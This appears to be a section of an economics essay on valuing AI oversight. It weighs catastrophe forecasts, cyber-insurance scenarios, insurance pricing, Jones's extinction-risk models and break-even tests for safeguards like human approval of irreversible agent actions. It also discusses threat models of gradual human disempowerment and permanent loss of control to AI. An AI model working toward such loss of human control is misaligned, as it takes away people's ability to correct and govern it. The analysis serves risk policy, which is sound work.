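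Coates's objection is much stronger for AI than for banks. The Basel Committee could count dozens of banking crises, but a similar estimate for AI has to take both the probability and the cost from a scenario. In *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), for example, an insider plants faulty code in the world's leading database software. The code introduces small errors for 15 months before anybody traces them, by which time the backups are corrupt too. The estimated cost is $4.5 trillion of world output over five years, and the yearly chance is about 1 in 100.

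Multiplying the scenario's $4.5 trillion loss by a 1 in 100 annual chance gives an expected loss of $45 billion a year. But Ruffle and colleagues took the 1 in 100 from expert opinion and describe it as "not rigorously determined". If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $4.5 billion a year. They intended the scenario as a test of how well companies would cope, not as a forecast, and it gives an analyst no basis for choosing between the two figures.

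### Asking forecasters

If the probability has to be a matter of opinion, it seems sensible to ask many people and record their answers. The organiser defines an event and a date, collects forecasts, lets people see each other's reasons, and takes the median.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert put the chance at 12% and the median superforecaster at about 2%. If the risk is the same every year, these are annual chances of about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. Months of discussion and payments for good arguments did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

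Wording also affects survey estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. A different group of respondents was asked about the chance of this happening through people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. One route to an outcome can't be more likely than all routes combined, so at least some of these estimates don't reflect firm beliefs.

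The main weakness of catastrophe forecasts is that nobody can check them in time to use the result. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and they have been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is reason to distrust old forecasts that depend on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the higher estimates of catastrophe are right, since AI can become very capable without causing a catastrophe.

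These forecasts also cover every kind of AI catastrophe, including deliberate attacks. To value oversight, an organiser would have to ask forecasters for two probabilities of catastrophe, one if firms keep a particular check and one if they drop it. Forecasters who disagree about the total risk might still agree about the difference between the two.

### Could $100 billion of damage cost several trillion?

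Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. They expect most of the loss to come from the reaction, as insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down, and investors sell. They cite two cyber scenarios from the University of Cambridge to support their estimate of the loss.

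In the database scenario, the world loses $4.5 trillion. The United States produced a little over a fifth of world output at the time, so its proportional share would be about $1 trillion. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) describes a scenario in which hackers shut down parts of the US power grid and leave 93 million people without electricity. This costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. Only the most extreme version of the database scenario, with a worldwide loss of $15 trillion, would cost the United States several trillion.

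The scenarios are also poor evidence that people would react so strongly. Ruffle and colleagues chose how far productivity, share prices and consumer spending would fall, then used an economic model to work out the effect on output. They therefore assumed the loss of confidence needed to turn $100 billion into trillions.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 give some idea of how much a reaction can add to direct losses. Trout and colleagues cite figures of $56 billion in direct losses in today's money and about $150 billion once lost output is included, which is 2.7 times the direct loss. At that rate, $100 billion of AI damage would cost about $270 billion in total. A total of several trillion dollars would require a reaction at least ten times as strong.

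The financial crisis of 2007–2009 is the best argument for the larger figure. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, calculated in 2009 that about $250 billion of expected losses on risky US mortgages had led to $4.7 trillion of lost world output, 19 times as much. Banks had borrowed heavily, and nobody knew which of them held the bad loans. Trout and colleagues see a similar weakness today, because AI companies account for about three quarters of the US stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared. If they are right, a disaster could set off a crash. But if AI shares are overpriced, the crash might have happened anyway, so only part of the loss would be due to the disaster, and a still smaller part to the missing check.

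The claim is therefore possible, but it assumes the financial system is fragile when the failure happens, so it shouldn't be used as the expected cost of a $100 billion failure. Many of the claim's authors also work for insurers or for a company that insures AI, and would benefit from more demand for insurance. Even a correct figure would not measure the external cost, because lost output includes the responsible firms' own losses and leaves out deaths and suffering.

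Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports on a later scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge, in which an attack on a major payments system would cost the world between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, depending on severity. The weighted average is $3.5 trillion, so the worst case can have a weight of at most about 9%. At that weight, it would still account for over 40% of the average.

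The two most severe versions of the database scenario assume equally large shocks, but the errors go unnoticed for 15 months in one and 24 months in the other. The extra nine months raise the loss from $8.8 trillion to $15 trillion. These amounts are only as reliable as the model, but the comparison suggests that oversight that uncovers gradual, hard-to-notice errors may be worth more than estimates based on past sudden failures would imply.

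A stress test could check the weak step in the $100 billion claim. In such a test, a supervisor describes a shock, and banks and insurers calculate whether they could absorb it. In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering one for AI. If the banks could absorb a sharp fall in AI shares and still lend, a loss of several trillion would look much less likely. The test would not measure how likely the shock is, or what it would cost people outside the financial system.

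### What insurance prices and exclusions reveal

Insurers have money at stake, so their prices might seem a better guide than anybody's scenario. A premium contains more than the expected loss, however:

premium = expected claims + expenses + charge for uncertainty

Suppose an insurer charges a firm a premium of $100,000, made up of $50,000 for expected claims, $25,000 for uncertainty about that estimate, and $25,000 for everything else. A new AI model then makes the insurer less sure of its estimate, so it raises the uncertainty charge to $75,000. The premium goes up by half although the expected claims are the same. The premium also leaves out any loss above the policy's limit.

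Insurers do not yet price most AI risk separately. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Nobody priced the AI risk in these policies, so a low premium is not evidence that the risk is low. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, warned in 2026 that insurers cannot price risks they cannot evaluate.

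Some insurers now exclude AI losses. This shows that they are unsure of the risk or fear many claims from one cause, but not that the expected loss is large. An insurer may sensibly refuse a risk that costs $1 million a year on average if it has a small chance of bankrupting the insurer. Exclusions can also increase the external cost, because a firm with few assets and no insurance will pay a smaller share of its victims' losses.

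Insurance covers only a fraction of the losses in the Cambridge scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015) reports that insurers would pay $21.4–71.1 billion for the power grid attack, which is 7–9% of the cost to the economy. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts all cyber insurance premiums in 2022 at about $9.2 billion, roughly 0.25% of the $3.5 trillion loss.

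Catastrophe bonds could in theory help estimate the probability of an AI disaster. Investors in these bonds receive high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest rate reflects how likely they think the disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because investors know far less about the risk than AI companies do.

The most informative price would be an insurer's discount for firms that keep their reviewers. If the insurer charged these firms $40,000 less than otherwise identical firms that don't, the difference would be roughly what it expects the reviewers to save in claims. An analyst would then need to add losses for which victims are never compensated.

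### Can a permanent loss of control have a price?

People could recover from all the losses discussed so far, but they might not recover from the one Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people lose the political influence they would need to object along with their economic importance. Each step in this process can save money and look reasonable by itself.

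This argument is about the future, and people could avoid the outcome. They would still own property and vote, and AI might help them monitor their institutions. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, thousands of harmless-looking decisions to remove a check could add up to a loss that no firm records in its accounts.

The economist Charles Jones has shown how to price the related risk of human extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, based largely on the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. At $10 million, a 1% risk of death costs each person $100,000, more than annual US output per person. Jones concluded in 2025 that most of the assumptions he tried would justify spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI's existential risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

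In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he weighs the risk against what AI adds to consumption. In its simplest model, society should keep using a dangerous AI as long as

extra growth ÷ yearly chance of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

Suppose AI adds 10% a year to consumption and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones compares the ratio of these rates, 10, with the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, which he puts at about 6 today. Because the ratio is higher, society should go ahead with AI. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the relative value of a year of life rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10.

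How long society accepts the risk of extinction depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, society stops after 40 years, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If it is worth a quarter as much, society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable.

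One argument for pricing these losses is that every decision about AI already trades this kind of risk against benefits, including the lives that better medicine would save. A rule that allowed no risk at all would forbid almost everything. The trade is made whether or not anyone names a price, but without a price it is harder for others to see and challenge.

Those who would treat human control as a constraint can reply that the calculation leaves out what they want to protect. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, people might stay alive and rich for a long time but have no say in anything. Jones's formula would count that as a gain. Surveys of what people would pay to keep control don't solve this, because most of those affected are not born yet and AI may come to shape the culture that forms people's preferences. Cost-benefit analysis also assumes that people can change course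 when they discover a mistake, so losing that ability is different from incurring a very large cost.

A limit seems better than a price for dealing with a permanent loss of control, if somebody can say what to limit. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that limits tend to work better than prices when harm rises steeply beyond some point and regulators are unsure how much compliance will cost. A gradual loss of control may well have such a point, though nobody knows where it is.

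A limit still implies a price for the loss it is meant to prevent, and its supporters should be willing to state that price. Suppose a limit costs $50 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a permanent loss of control by 1 in 10,000. Anyone who supports it for that reason alone values avoiding the loss at $500 trillion or more. That figure is less extreme than it sounds, since the lives of the US population alone, at $10 million each, come to about $3,400 trillion.

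### Deciding without a point estimate

For losses that people can recover from, a decision-maker can often turn the question round. Instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst calculates how high it would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself:

break-even chance = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ (share of the loss prevented × size of the loss)

Suppose a rule that a person must approve irreversible actions by AI agents costs an industry $2 billion a year and would prevent half of the catastrophes in question. The rule also stops everyday errors. If that saves $1.5 billion a year, the catastrophes only have to justify the remaining $0.5 billion:

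| Size of the loss | Break-even chance per year | After counting everyday savings |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (direct damage only) | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 |
| $270 billion (a reaction like that after 9/11) | 1 in 68 | 1 in 270 |
| $3 trillion (a financial crisis) | 1 in 750 | 1 in 3,000 |

Suppose informed people put the chance between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 a year. With the everyday savings included, the rule is worth its cost throughout that range if the loss is $3 trillion, but never within it if the loss is $100 billion. If the loss is $270 billion, the answer depends on the chance. An average of the three rows would hide this. A range is more useful if the analyst says which assumption moves it, because more research on that assumption could change the decision. Here, that assumption is the strength of the economic reaction.

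Break-even analysis still requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a chance of 1 in 270 is believable, and the share of catastrophes that the rule would prevent is also a guess, though drills and planted errors can improve it. But people who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even chance.

Regulators can combine such cost estimates with limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below that limit, it requires employers to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and it has little concern with risks below about 1 in a million a year.

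Nobody can measure the yearly chance of losing control of AI well enough to apply a limit to it. A regulator can instead set limits on measurable things, such as how much of a country's critical work depends on one model, how long a hospital must be able to run without AI, or how much an agent can do before somebody stops it. If staff take ten minutes to stop an agent and the most it may put at risk is $1 million, it should not be able to move more than $100,000 a minute. The $1 million is a judgement, but an unannounced drill can test whether staff take ten minutes to stop the agent.
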